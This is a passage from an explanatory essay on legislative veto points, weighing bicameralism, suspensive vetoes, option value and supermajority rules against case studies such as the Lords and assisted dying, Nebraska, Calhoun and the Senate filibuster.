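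Legislatures are more like this second kind of jury, since their members debate openly and can negotiate over the text. But talking too early may make people adopt one another's errors. In a model by Rogers (2001), which Testa describes, two chambers assess the situation independently, then share what they have learned while reconciling their bills. In the model, this produces better laws than a single chamber does.

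Testa also describes a model by Iaryczower and colleagues (2013) in which the second chamber learns from the size of the majority in the first. If members have imperfect information about a bill's quality, a wide margin suggests that many of them thought it was good, so the second chamber may sensibly reject bills that only just passed. This uses some of the information that would be lost in two separate majority votes. It works less well when the margin mostly reflects party discipline, because members who vote as their leaders tell them reveal little about what they know.

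### A veto player who wants to look competent

Reviewers may also care more about their careers than about the right result. Gratton and Morelli (2021), in *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, study a proposer and a veto player who both want voters to think them competent. Each is competent with probability π. A competent proposer designs a good reform, which gives voters a benefit A, while an incompetent one can design only a bad reform, which does them harm D. A competent veto player blocks only bad reforms, while an incompetent one cannot tell which reforms are bad. Voters see what both politicians do, and with probability α they also see the results of an enacted reform before the legislature's term ends.

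An incompetent proposer always proposes something, because proposing nothing would reveal the incompetence at once. Without a veto, every reform passes, and voters can expect to gain

πA − (1 − π)D.

With a veto, a good reform passes if the veto player is competent, or is incompetent but lets it through, which happens with probability σ. A bad reform passes only if both politicians are incompetent and the veto player lets it through. Voters can then expect

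π[π + (1 − π)σ]A − (1 − π)²σD.

The result depends on how often an incompetent veto player lets reforms through. If a bad reform passes and voters see its results, they know the veto player is incompetent, since a competent one would have blocked it. Blocking is safer, because nobody learns whether a blocked reform was good. But a veto player who blocked everything would also look incompetent, because voters know that competent ones let good reforms through. In equilibrium, an incompetent veto player therefore passes some reforms and blocks others. The more visible the results of reforms are, the riskier it is to pass one, and the more an incompetent veto player blocks.

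Suppose 60% of politicians are competent, a good reform is worth 1, and a bad one is worth −0.4. Under the two formulas, a veto then helps voters only if an incompetent veto player lets through more than about 45% of reforms. This happens only when α is below roughly 0.69.

| Chance that results become visible (α) | Share an incompetent veto player passes | Chance of a good reform passing | Chance of a bad reform passing | Voters' expected gain |
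|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value, no veto | – | 60% | 40% | 0.440 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 50% | 9% | 0.463 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% | 8% | 0.448 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 45% | 6% | 0.429 |

In this example, the veto stops most bad reforms however clearly voters can see results. But when voters see results more clearly, incompetent veto players block more good reforms to protect their reputations. Voters lose out because they see only the results of reforms that pass. If they could also find out what a blocked reform would have done, for instance because a neighbouring country adopted it, a needless veto would be riskier for the politician who cast it.

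Gratton and Morelli prove more generally that a veto is better for voters at every level of visibility if π is no greater than D/A, because bad reforms are then common enough or harmful enough to be the main concern. The same is true if nearly all politicians are competent, because incompetent veto players are then rare and let most reforms through, knowing that most are good. They also prove that high visibility can make a veto harmful between these extremes. With the benefit and harm used above, this can happen only when between about 44% and 73% of politicians are competent.

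Where a veto exists, greater visibility reduces voters' welfare if D/A is less than π/(1 − π), that is, if the average proposal does more good than harm. (The published statement of this proposition reverses the inequality, but the proof gives it correctly.) In an emergency, when inaction does much more harm than a wrong action, D/A is small and voters may prefer fewer vetoes. Gratton and Morelli recommend more vetoes for policies that voters find hard to evaluate or whose effects appear only in the distant future, and fewer for policies with quick and visible results.

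A veto player who cared only about voters' welfare would avoid the problem of reputation, which is an argument for giving vetoes to people who do not face election. In the example, an incompetent but public-spirited veto player would let every reform through, and the veto would raise voters' expected gain to 0.536. But this gain depends on the veto player weighing benefits and harms as voters do. One who thought that the harm from a bad reform was 1.6 instead of 0.4 would block every reform they could not judge. The expected gain would then fall to 0.36, less than with no veto.

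Politicians who write constitutions may also choose the wrong number of vetoes. When results are hard to see, incompetent politicians prefer a system without vetoes, even if voters would be better off with one. When results are easy to see, incompetent proposers like vetoes because a blocked reform cannot reveal their incompetence, and competent veto players like them because they offer a chance to show good judgement. Gratton and Morelli conclude that a convention of mostly competent politicians could adopt too many vetoes if most of them expected to hold one.

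The model makes vetoes look better by assuming that competent veto players never make mistakes, but it also leaves out any benefit from deterrence, because its incompetent proposers propose bad reforms whether or not they face a veto. The threshold of 0.69 comes from a single invented case. Applying the theory to a real legislature would require measures of competence and visibility, and Gratton and Morelli call for methods of measuring how soon and how precisely voters can evaluate policies.

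### How many good bills die for each bad one?

In *The Unicameral Legislature in Nebraska*, the legal scholar Lester Orfield (1935) discussed the state's decision to replace its two-chamber legislature with a single chamber. Gratton and Morelli quote his estimate, from the same year, that for each poor measure that two chambers defeat, it is likely that "two or more good measures fail".

If Orfield was right, a second chamber would be worthwhile only if a bad law did at least twice as much harm as a good law did good. In the earlier example, where half of the proposals were good, the second reviewer stopped about three good proposals for every four bad ones. The same reviewer would match Orfield's ratio if 72% of the original proposals were good. His claim is therefore arithmetically possible, but the ratio depends as much on the quality of the bills as on the second chamber.

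Nobody seems to have measured the ratio directly. Measuring it would require judging the merits of bills that never took effect, and people who disagree about politics would judge them differently. Counting failed bills is much easier. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, American state legislatures considered 191,600 bills in their 2025 and 2026 sessions and sent 9.7% of them to governors, who vetoed 4.4% of those. Governors therefore vetoed only about 0.4% of all the bills. Many of the other failed bills may have been duplicates, gestures or early drafts of bills that later passed, so these figures are little help in estimating how many good laws the states lost.

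Nebraska's experience is hard to interpret. The Nebraska Legislature's *History of the Nebraska Unicameral* reports that the last two-chamber session, in 1935, passed 192 bills in 110 days, and that the first single-chamber session, in 1937, passed 214 in 98 days. Members introduced about half as many bills in 1937, so the share that passed roughly doubled, from about one in six to more than one in three. One would expect this increase if the second chamber had been stopping many bills. But the reform also cut the number of legislators from 133 to 43 and ended party labels, and one cannot tell from the totals whether the additional laws were good.

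Other states do not show that a second chamber reduces the number of laws. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* describes a comparison of the four American states that have changed their number of chambers. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average after adding a second chamber, though Georgia's increase was not statistically significant. Nebraska also passed more after abolishing one. A second chamber can start bills as well as block them, so it could raise or lower the total. The article calls the data illustrative at best because there are only four cases, spread over 150 years.

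Research on economic growth offers indirect evidence about whether the laws that a veto might stop would have been good. In *More Laws, More Growth?*, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025) studied the text of laws that American states passed between 1965 and 2012. Because rich states may pass more laws, the three researchers looked at increases in legislation that they could trace to states borrowing from one another. In a 2023 draft, they estimated that 10% more legislation of this kind raised growth in output per person over two years by about 0.15 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.1%. The benefit was smaller where existing law was more detailed. They attribute the benefit mainly to clauses that specify what happens in particular circumstances, which make businesses more willing to invest.

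If additional laws usually have this effect, a veto that stops them sacrifices considerable growth. But states tend to copy policies that have succeeded elsewhere, so borrowed laws, unlike new ones, have already been tested in practice. Ash and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. Dawson and Seater (2013) found that American growth was lower when federal regulations filled more pages, and Gratton and colleagues (2021) found that electoral incentives led Italian politicians to produce too many laws, which reduced growth. Orfield's ratio may therefore be roughly right for bills that copy a successful law but far off for bills that politicians write mainly to appear productive.

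## When is delay worth its price?

A veto that only postpones a bill delays a good law rather than blocking it, so Orfield's complaint about lost good measures has less force. It also protects less against bad laws, because a bad bill may still pass a year later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what happens in the meantime.

During a delay, tempers may cool, as Madison hoped in *The Federalist 63*. Calmer people can judge the same facts better, and cooling may take only weeks. New information may arrive, but this takes as long as the research or experience behind it, and perhaps nobody will do the research. Opponents may also organise. That improves the decision if it brings in people the bill would hurt who had not heard of it, but a rich lobby can use the time too. A bill that fails after a delay may have failed for any of these reasons, so its failure does not show that the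 delay helped.

### A suspensive veto in practice

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected second chamber, has a suspensive veto over most bills. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, describe how the elected House of Commons can override it under the Parliament Act 1911. After the Lords reject a bill in one parliamentary session, the Commons must pass an identical bill in the next. At least a year must pass between the Commons' vote on the principle of the bill in the first session and its final vote in the second. If the Lords reject the bill again, it becomes law without their consent. Failing to finish a bill before the session ends counts as rejecting it, so the Lords cannot prevent an override by never voting. The Commons has used this procedure only seven times since 1911.

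The year starts before the Lords receive the bill, so much of the real delay comes from having to begin again in a new session. The second bill must be identical to the first, which makes it harder to use anything people learn during the delay. If the Lords discover a flaw and the Commons corrects it without their agreement, the Commons loses its power to override them. The Commons can attach "suggested amendments" to the second bill, but the Lords have never accepted one.

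A recent bill on assisted dying shows how hard it is to judge whether a delay was useful. In June 2025 the Commons voted by a majority of 23 to let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death. The Institute for Government, a British research organisation, reports that a Lords committee first took evidence on the bill. Members then tabled over 1,200 amendments, and time ran out after 14 days of detailed debate. By then the Lords had agreed to three amendments, according to England and Fox. The bill's sponsor in the Lords, Charlie Falconer, accused opponents of "pure obstructionism", according to AFP's *Assisted dying bill scuppered as UK advocates vow to fight on* (2026). The Bishop of Newcastle told the Lords that adequate scrutiny was a "moral necessity", according to Church Times' *Assisted-dying Bill falls in House of Lords* (2026).

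In September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270, according to the Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Defenders of the Lords can say that the delay gave elected members time to change their minds, and that members did so freely because the government was neutral. It is less clear that members had learned anything new. Opponents warned that relatives might coerce vulnerable people, and a cancer surgeon in the Commons said that his own six-month prognoses were wrong as often as right, but members could have weighed both points in 2025. The change may therefore have come more from second thoughts, or from better-organised opposition, than from new information.

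The Scottish Parliament, which has no second chamber, changed its mind about a similar bill. It backed the bill in principle by 70 votes to 56, then rejected it at the final stage in March 2026 by 69 to 57, according to CMS's *End of the road?* (2026). A chamber can give itself time to reconsider by voting on a bill more than once.

If the Commons was right in 2025 and wrong in 2026, the people harmed are those who would have used the law. A year's delay has the same effect as an absolute veto for a patient with six months to live. Lauren Edwards, who reintroduced the bill, predicted that assisted dying would come to Britain, but "not soon enough".

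The strength of a suspensive veto also depends on who sponsors the bill. A government can usually find time for a second attempt, but the assisted dying bill was a private member's bill, introduced by a member outside the government. Such bills lapse at the end of a session, and their sponsors may never get a second attempt because they do not control the Commons' timetable. England and Fox note that the Commons has never used the Parliament Act to pass a private member's bill, and that two earlier attempts to bring back identical private members' bills failed.

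### What keeping a choice open is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that a planner who builds whenever the average benefit exceeds the average harm will build too readily, because building now gives up the chance to use what the planner would have learned by waiting. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

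Suppose an irreversible act has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of doing harm of 120. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, which is better than never acting. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which result to expect, and that a benefit next year counts for 90% as much as one today. Someone who waits will act only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54. This is 42 more than acting now, because waiting avoids an expected harm of 48 and loses 6 by delaying the benefit.

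| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible act, and the year reveals the result | 12 | 54 |
| Same, but undoing a bad result limits the total loss to 10 | 56 | 54 |
| Irreversible act, and waiting itself costs 50 | 12 | 4 |
| Irreversible act, and a study in that year is right 80% of the time | 12 | 34.6 |
| Irreversible act, and the year reveals nothing | 12 | 10.8 |

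The second row shows why reversibility matters so much. When the loss from a mistake is only 10, acting at once and correcting the mistake afterwards is slightly better than waiting. The fourth row shows that the information need not be perfect. In this example, even a study that is right 57% of the time would justify waiting, if waiting did no harm beyond delaying the benefit.

Once the information has arrived, further delay only does harm. A second year of delay would reduce the value of waiting from 54 to 48.6. This favours a suspensive veto that expires when people have had time to learn, since the holder of an absolute veto can keep blocking a measure after everyone knows that it would work.

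Emergencies are the obvious objection to delay, because the existing situation does harm while the government waits. If that harm exceeds 42 in the example, acting now is better even though the act is irreversible. A constitution that imposes the same delay on every bill will therefore hold up some emergency measures that should pass at once, and one that allows exceptions must specify who can declare an emergency.

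Inaction can also be irreversible. An epidemic may spread beyond control, or a species may die out, while a legislature waits for better evidence. Suppose the opportunity to act may disappear during the year. If losing it leaves things as they are, waiting is still better unless the chance of losing it exceeds about 78%. If losing it also causes harm worth 100 today, acting now is better once the chance exceeds about 27%. Anyone who defends a delay because an act is irreversible therefore has to ask whether the consequences of waiting are irreversible too.

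### Why groups may wait badly

The calculation so far assumes a single decision-maker. The option to wait can't hurt one person, who can always act at once, but it can hurt a group. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study voters who can approve an irreversible project now or vote on it again later. In their main example, each voter has an even chance of gaining 1 from the project in each period, and everyone pays a cost c per period. Voters know whether they would gain now, but not whether they would gain later.

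If the first vote is final and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a simple majority is the best rule. If voters can wait, the best threshold rises to between 7/11 (63.6%) and about two thirds, and simple majority becomes the worst rule, worse even than unanimity.

This happens because voters consider what a later majority will do. In a large group that decides by simple majority, a project that fails now has about an even chance of passing later. Suppose a good project costs 0.2 per period. If the group approves it at once, a voter who would not gain now can expect 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 over both periods. If the group waits, the voter has an even chance of a project worth 0.3 in the second period, or 0.15 on average. The voter therefore blocks a project that they expect to benefit from.

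Voters face the opposite temptation when a project is bad. If the cost is 0.8, a voter who would gain now can expect 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 from immediate approval, but −0.15 from waiting, because the others may impose the project later, when this voter may gain nothing from it. The voter therefore supports a project they expect to lose from, to collect this period's gain while it is available.

Under a two-thirds rule, a large group would almost never approve the project at the second vote, so waiting has almost no value. The first voter then accepts the good project, and the second voter rejects the bad one. In this model, a higher threshold helps by making later approval less likely, which can lead voters to approve good projects sooner.

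Messner and Polborn also find that a group of more than five does better on average with one final simple-majority vote than with the option to wait, even if it uses the best single threshold for both votes. The group can avoid this loss by setting a low threshold for the first vote and one of at least 7/11 for the second. The Parliament Act does the opposite, since a bill needs the Lords' consent at first but can pass without it later. Messner and Polborn doubt that rising thresholds would usually be practical, because it is hard to tell objectively whether a proposal is new or an old one in disguise.

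Their result depends on voters being unsure how a project will affect them. They suggest that voters are unsure in this way about joining the euro or changing a constitution. People mostly know whether they would gain from job quotas, so waiting would teach them little about their own interests. When voters' interests never change, simple majority is again the best rule. The result also depends on which projects come up for a vote. If every project cost exactly 0.25, simple majority would be best whether or not the group could wait.

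Being able to undo a mistake with little loss weakens the case for waiting when one person decides, but in Messner and Polborn's model it does not weaken the case for a supermajority rule. If the group has at most a 50% chance of being able to reverse a project without loss, the best threshold for approval lies between 7/11 and 3/4, with the same threshold applying to reversal. In a large group, a simple majority approves a project whenever slightly more than half of the voters currently gain, almost regardless of how much the others lose. A supermajority approves mainly projects that cost so little that people who lose today will accept them too.

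Messner and Polborn assume that information arrives whether or not the group acts. They contrast this with models by Strulovici and Callander, in which people learn about a risky option only by trying it. In that case people learn nothing by waiting, so a limited trial is better. If a government could first carry out a tenth of the earlier act, which had a 60% chance of success, and so learn whether the rest would work, the trial would be worth 1.2 on average. Completing the act a year later only if the trial succeeded would add 48.6, for a total of 49.8. Montesquieu's favoured rule, under which a decree lapses after a year unless the people approve it, also lets people learn this way, provided a year's trial does no permanent harm.

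A country can also learn from trials elsewhere. Assisted dying is legal in Australia, Belgium and Spain, so British legislators can study its effects without changing their own law. A compulsory waiting period, whether for a constitutional amendment or for training an AI model, is easier to justify if someone can say what people will learn during it and from where.

### Laws whose faults show late

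Politicians may rush a law because voters will discover its faults only after the next election. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) studies politicians like those in Gratton and Morelli's model. Here they face no veto player and have until the end of a parliamentary term to build a reputation. Voters can tell whether a reform is good only after civil servants have put it into effect. Until then, passing a reform makes a politician look competent.

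Suppose half of politicians are competent and a competent one has a good reform 60% of the time. If a reform has a 50% chance of taking effect before the term ends, incompetent politicians pass their bad reforms 26% of the time. If the chance is only 20%, they pass them 49% of the time. If it is above about 71%, they never pass them, because voters would be too likely to find them out.

Too many laws also overload the civil service, which then takes longer to implement each one. The longer implementation takes, the safer it is for politicians to pass bad laws, so a brief period of political instability can leave a country with too many bad laws for a long time.

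Gratton and colleagues think this happened in Italy after the Cold War. The old party system collapsed, and the average expected career of a member of parliament fell from 11.5 years to 6.5. They analysed 75,865 laws from 1948 to 2016. New legislation rose from about 261,000 words a quarter to 475,000, sentences became longer, and references to other laws roughly doubled. Germany also went through the end of the Cold War and the creation of the European single market, but it had no comparable break.

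They also compared Italian politicians with one another, using labour-market earnings as a measure of competence. In parliaments that ended early, less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws. This is better evidence for the theory than the national totals, which could have risen for many other reasons. But earnings are a crude measure of skill at making laws, and a badly drafted law may still do more good than harm.

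If Gratton and colleagues are right, delaying a bill could encourage bad reforms. Voters see a law's faults only once it is in force, so a year's delay leaves less time for them to appear before the election. In the example, if the delay reduced the chance of exposure from 50% to 20%, incompetent politicians would try to pass bad reforms almost twice as often. Longer parliamentary terms would have the opposite effect.

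Gratton and colleagues suggest that more checks and balances could reduce the number of laws. But Italy already had many veto players, and its governments found ways around parliament. They relied more on executive orders and delegated legislation, so the share of ordinary laws among new legislation fell from 86% to 46%. They also bundled unrelated measures, and the average law grew from 3.7 pages to 12.8.

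Passing laws quickly does not always speed up the response to an emergency. In the four years after an earthquake struck L'Aquila in 2009, the authorities issued 5 special laws, 73 prime ministerial decrees, 720 municipal regulations and hundreds of other orders for the city. Gratton and colleagues, who take these figures from a newspaper, cite them as an example of legislation delaying rebuilding. They doubt that politicians will readily agree to limit the number of laws, because those who pass no reforms lose a chance to look competent.

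## Do veto points protect minorities, and which ones?

A minority needs a lasting veto if the majority will still want to harm it after a year's delay. A unanimity rule gives everyone such a veto. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain how close to unanimity they think a sensible constitution should come.

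### The best rule in Buchanan and Tullock's theory

Buchanan and Tullock imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which questions will come up or which side they will be on. Of the two kinds of cost this person expects, external costs are the losses from decisions that other people take against the person's interest. For example, if any one resident of a town could order road repairs at public expense, residents would order too many for their own streets, because their neighbours would pay most of the bill. Requiring two residents to agree would reduce such orders, and requiring three would reduce them further. Expected external costs fall to zero only when everyone must agree, since nobody would consent to a loss.

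Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement, plus the value of the bargains they fail to make. These costs rise as more people must agree, slowly at first and then steeply. The best rule has the lowest total. The table uses invented figures to show what an average resident of a town of 100 people might expect to lose each year.

| Residents who must agree | Decision costs | External costs, road repairs | Total, road repairs | External costs, land seizures | Total, land seizures |
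|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| 51 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 300 | 310 |
| 67 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 200 | 215 |
| 80 | 25 | 13 | 38 | 130 | 155 |
| 95 | 60 | 4 | 64 | 40 | 100 |
| 100 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

For road repairs, the best of these rules requires 67 residents to agree. Seizing land could cost a resident ten times as much, so the best rule requires 95. Buchanan and Tullock therefore want near-unanimity for decisions that could cause severe losses, especially of property or other established rights. They see no reason for the lowest total to fall at exactly half the voters plus one, and treat simple majority as one possible rule among many.

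The voting rule also affects whether the government should handle a matter at all. If leaving the roads to private arrangements would cost the average resident 60, public repairs are worthwhile when 51, 67 or 80 residents must agree, but not when one resident can order them or when 95 must agree.

Unanimity is so hard to reach because it makes every person's consent indispensable. Suppose a drainage scheme would bring 100 residents a total benefit of 1,000. If all must agree, any one of them can demand most of the 1,000 in return for a signature, and the most stubborn will gain the most. If 80 signatures are enough, the organisers can pass over anyone who asks too much. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes some American towns where a fifth of the property owners in an area could block an exception to the zoning rules. Supporters therefore needed the consent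 of the other four fifths, which is much easier to get than the consent of all.

Because of these costs, Buchanan did not expect people to choose unanimity for everyday decisions, as The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) points out.

### Two chambers chosen on different bases

A second chamber is another way to require wider agreement. In *The Bicameral Legislature*, Buchanan and Tullock consider nine voters, three each from Labor, Property and Trade. In the House, each interest elects its own representative, so Labor and Property can combine to pass a law that harms Trade. In the Senate, each of three districts contains one voter from each interest, and a senator needs two of the three votes to win. If the bill depends on a senator who won with a Trade vote, it must include something for Trade. But if both chambers had the same districts, the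 same coalition would control both, and the second chamber would require more bargaining without protecting anyone.

Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2011), in *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, restate the argument in numbers. In a single chamber with many districts, about a quarter of the voters can be enough to win, because a coalition needs only half of the votes in half of the districts. So small a coalition can succeed when its members care intensely about particular projects and trade votes to get them, while other voters care much less. With two chambers, the coalition needs a quarter of the voters to control each one. If the districts cut across each other completely and the two quarters overlap only by chance, it needs

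1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16

of the voters, or about 44%. To make a coalition this large necessary in a single chamber, one would have to require the votes of seven eighths of its members. That would obstruct ordinary laws as well, whereas two chambers add little difficulty when both sides feel equally strongly.

Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that no country has chambers that differ so completely. In Wyoming, which has a single House district, the same people choose the representative and both senators. Buchanan and Tullock's argument also concerns a particular danger, that a minority will trade votes to gain benefits at everyone else's expense. A second chamber does little to protect a group that makes up a tenth of the voters in every district of both chambers, because the group can lose in every district.

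### Harm from doing nothing

Buchanan and Tullock measure a voting rule's external costs, which come from decisions that a government takes. People can also lose because the government fails to act. The political scientist Douglas Rae gave both kinds of loss equal weight in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969).

A committee of five illustrates his approach. If each member decides independently and is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, there are 32 equally likely combinations of views. The table shows the number of combinations in which a given member loses.

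| Votes needed to pass | Member wanted the change, but it failed | Member opposed the change, but it passed | Total losses out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Someone who wants only to avoid unwanted changes will prefer unanimity, but someone who also counts the wanted changes that are blocked will prefer a simple majority. Under a simple majority, each member of a five-person committee gets their way in 22 of the 32 possible combinations of votes. Taylor (1969) proved Rae's result mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

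The result depends on the two losses being equally bad. In this committee, four votes is the best requirement if an unwanted change hurts between 1.5 and 4 times as much as missing a wanted one, and unanimity is best if it hurts more than 4 times as much. Rae recognises that a conservative would probably give more weight to unwanted change. A religious minority that fears a ban on its worship has good reason to do the same. People whom the law already treats badly have reason to give more weight to missing a wanted change. Whether a minority should want a veto therefore depends on whether it has more to fear from new laws or existing ones.

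Majority rule also looks worse if the same people always vote together. Rae calculates that if three of the five members form a bloc and vote among themselves to settle their position, each of them gets their way three quarters of the time. The other two get their way only half the time, by luck. Under unanimity, with everyone voting independently, they would still get their way only 17 times in 32. So even these outsiders gain much from a veto only if unwanted changes hurt them more than missing changes they want.

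### Could the losers pay for change?

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock answer the complaint about inaction by arguing that a harmful status quo would not survive a universal veto if people could compensate one another and bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of harm to each of 100 residents, $3,000 in total, and a filter would cost the owner $2,000. If each resident pays the owner $25 to install the filter, the owner gains $500 and each resident gains $5, so everyone agrees and the smoke stops. They conclude that if no payment could win everyone's agreement, the supposed harm was "only apparent and not real".

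This argument is persuasive where the people involved have money and the harm is easy to price. But the residents in the example must pay to stop someone else from harming them, because the factory is allowed to smoke under the status quo. If they are poor and can afford only 10 each, they can raise only 1,000, which is too little to get the filter built. By Buchanan and Tullock's test, the smoke then does no real harm, although the residents breathe as much of it as before. Bargaining is also difficult, because the owner may hold out for nearly 3,000 and each resident may pretend not to mind the smoke in the hope that the neighbours will pay.

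Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, made the more basic objection that no rule can secure everyone's consent when people want incompatible things. If the owner of a chimney wants it to smoke and a resident wants it to stop, one of them must live with a result they did not accept. A rule that keeps the status quo until everyone agrees determines in advance that this will be the person who wants change. Rae remarks that under such a rule a person may keep a twenty-seventh fur coat even if it could have paid to feed someone else's sick child.

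Unanimity may also be a poor way to find changes that benefit everyone. *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto* (Dougherty and Edward, 2005) compares how well the two rules select outcomes that can't be improved for one person without making someone else worse off, in votes on a single policy scale. When proposals were random, majority rule was almost always better than unanimity at selecting them. When people proposed their own favourite policies, majority rule did at least as well as unanimity.

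Suppose, for example, that three voters want policies of 2, 5 and 8, and the status quo is 9. All three would prefer 8 to the status quo, and any policy between 2 and 8 meets the test. Under unanimity, the voter at 8 accepts only proposals between 7 and 9. If the next proposal is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 12, it has a one in twelve chance of passing and landing between 2 and 8. Under majority rule, the chance is one in two. However, the majority's choice may leave the voter at 8 worse off, and preventing such losses was the reason for wanting unanimity.

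Parisi and Klick (2002), in *The Differential Calculus of Consent*, argue that requiring more votes reduces free-riding inside coalitions and so makes political bargains more valuable. They conclude that the best rule is closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock thought. The choice of rule therefore depends on how people bargain as well as on how many must agree.

### Can majority rule protect minorities better?

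In 2004 the political scientist Anthony McGann argued that majority rule protects minorities best, because it lets them overturn decisions that hurt them. Other critics of vetoes often concede that vetoes make minorities safer.

One of his examples has eight voters, with three in group A, three in group B and two in group C. If a law needs five votes, any two groups can pass it. A and B may agree to exclude C, but C can then offer either of them a better deal. If a law needs six votes, A and B can still pass whatever they agree on, but neither can replace the other with C. The six-vote rule, which was supposed to protect minorities, leaves the smallest group with no bargaining power.

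If a law needs seven votes to pass, A, B and C each have a veto. C can stop a new law that would harm it, but it cannot repeal an old one that A or B wants to keep.

McGann's general proof considers the worst outcome a voter could be stuck with, even after seeking allies among the other voters. Requiring more votes for change can only add to the outcomes that the voter and any allies cannot overturn. Someone who did not know their future position and wanted to avoid the worst outcome would therefore choose majority rule. This reasoning gives no weight to stability, and the freedom to form new coalitions also lets others overturn laws that a minority values.

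He adds that a veto preserves the wording of a law but not its effects. Officials and judges may reinterpret the law, and technology may change what it does in practice. If computers make an old privacy law useless, for example, the people who relied on it need every veto player's consent to restore their protection.

Vote trading can help a minority that cares about an issue much more than the majority does. Buchanan and Tullock suggested that a national referendum might deny Southern Democrats free radio time, but that Congress would never do so, because the group's supporters would trade their votes on other bills to stop it.

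McGann points to the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway, where parliaments decide by majority but parties have often shared power. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, offer similar evidence from Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, which they describe as among the most majoritarian democracies in the world. In 2024 the American organisation Freedom House gave each of the five between 97 and 100 points out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

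These countries show that minorities can be reasonably secure without a second chamber or a filibuster. But the countries are also rich and have independent courts, constitutions that are fairly hard to amend, and mostly proportional elections, so the voting rule in parliament cannot be the only reason. A national score can also obscure how a small group is treated, such as the Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland.

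McGann's argument is weakest where a minority has no prospect of finding allies. In Northern Ireland, the Ulster Unionist Party governed continuously from 1921 to 1972, and the mainly Catholic nationalist minority never had a chance to split the party's majority. A new coalition also comes too late for people the previous one killed or expelled.

Permanent divisions are a problem for Buchanan and Tullock too. In their model, voters favour fair rules because they don't know who will win later. They admit that their analysis has "little relevance" for a society with racial, religious or ethnic blocs whose alliances are predictable, if one alliance already has the advantage when people choose the constitution. They add that it can still apply to a diverse society in which people move between groups and coalitions change. But minorities most need protection where groups and coalitions stay fixed.

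### Calhoun's veto for the South

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice president, designed a veto for a permanent minority in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, after his death. He thought a majority of voters would use the government to enrich itself at the minority's expense, as selfishly as an individual would. His remedy, the "concurrent majority", would give each major interest in society its own say in making and carrying out the laws or "a veto on their execution", as quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?*.

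A veto on carrying out laws would apply to old laws as well as new ones. Rae connects this with Calhoun's politics. South Carolina had objected to federal tariffs in 1828, and by the 1840s the South was increasingly at a disadvantage in federal policy. A power to block new laws would have left the tariffs in place, so Calhoun needed a way to escape existing policy too. But if every interest can end any policy, a government can keep only the policies they all support.

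Calhoun's theory protected the South as a minority, as Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes, and his ideas later found a place in the Confederate constitution. In practice this meant the white South. Enslaved people were a majority of South Carolina's population, but Calhoun did not count them as an interest with its own veto. His scheme would have protected slaveholders from the national majority but given the people they enslaved no protection from slaveholders.

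The South had something like Calhoun's veto for decades. Political scientists including Barry Weingast have argued that a balance of slave and free states in the Senate let southern states block hostile laws until the 1850s. Giving the veto to a different minority would still leave the question of who acts for the group, and the people who already dominate it are likely to do so.

### The filibuster and civil rights

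The Senate filibuster, unlike Calhoun's veto, belongs to no particular group, but southern senators used it for much of the twentieth century to preserve racial segregation and white supremacy. The House passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed none of them. Before 1964 the Senate had never voted to end a filibuster against a civil rights bill.

In September 1966 senators voted 54 to 42 in favor of ending debate on a bill that would have banned racial discrimination in much of the housing market. The rule at the time required two thirds of those voting, or 64 votes, so the motion fell ten short and the bill died. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, opposed the bill. In 1968 he supported a revised version, the Senate ended debate by 65 votes to 32, and Congress passed the Fair Housing Act.

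Defenders of the filibuster could point out that it only delayed the law, which eventually passed with wide support. But families whom landlords turned away during the delay received nothing in return. The compensation that Buchanan and Tullock describe would have required these families to pay landlords and white neighbours to stop discriminating. Most people would find that payment unjust, because they do not accept that anyone had a right to discriminate.

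The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1956 that Americans had used the filibuster, equal representation of the states and judicial review far more often to obstruct fundamental rights than to protect them. Such a count misses any oppressive bills that politicians never proposed because they expected a veto. Yet Dahl also saw no evidence that the United States protected rights better than European democracies with fewer checks. Levitsky and Ziblatt cite the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg's observation that such checks have often benefited powerful groups, such as slaveholders and later the defenders of segregation.

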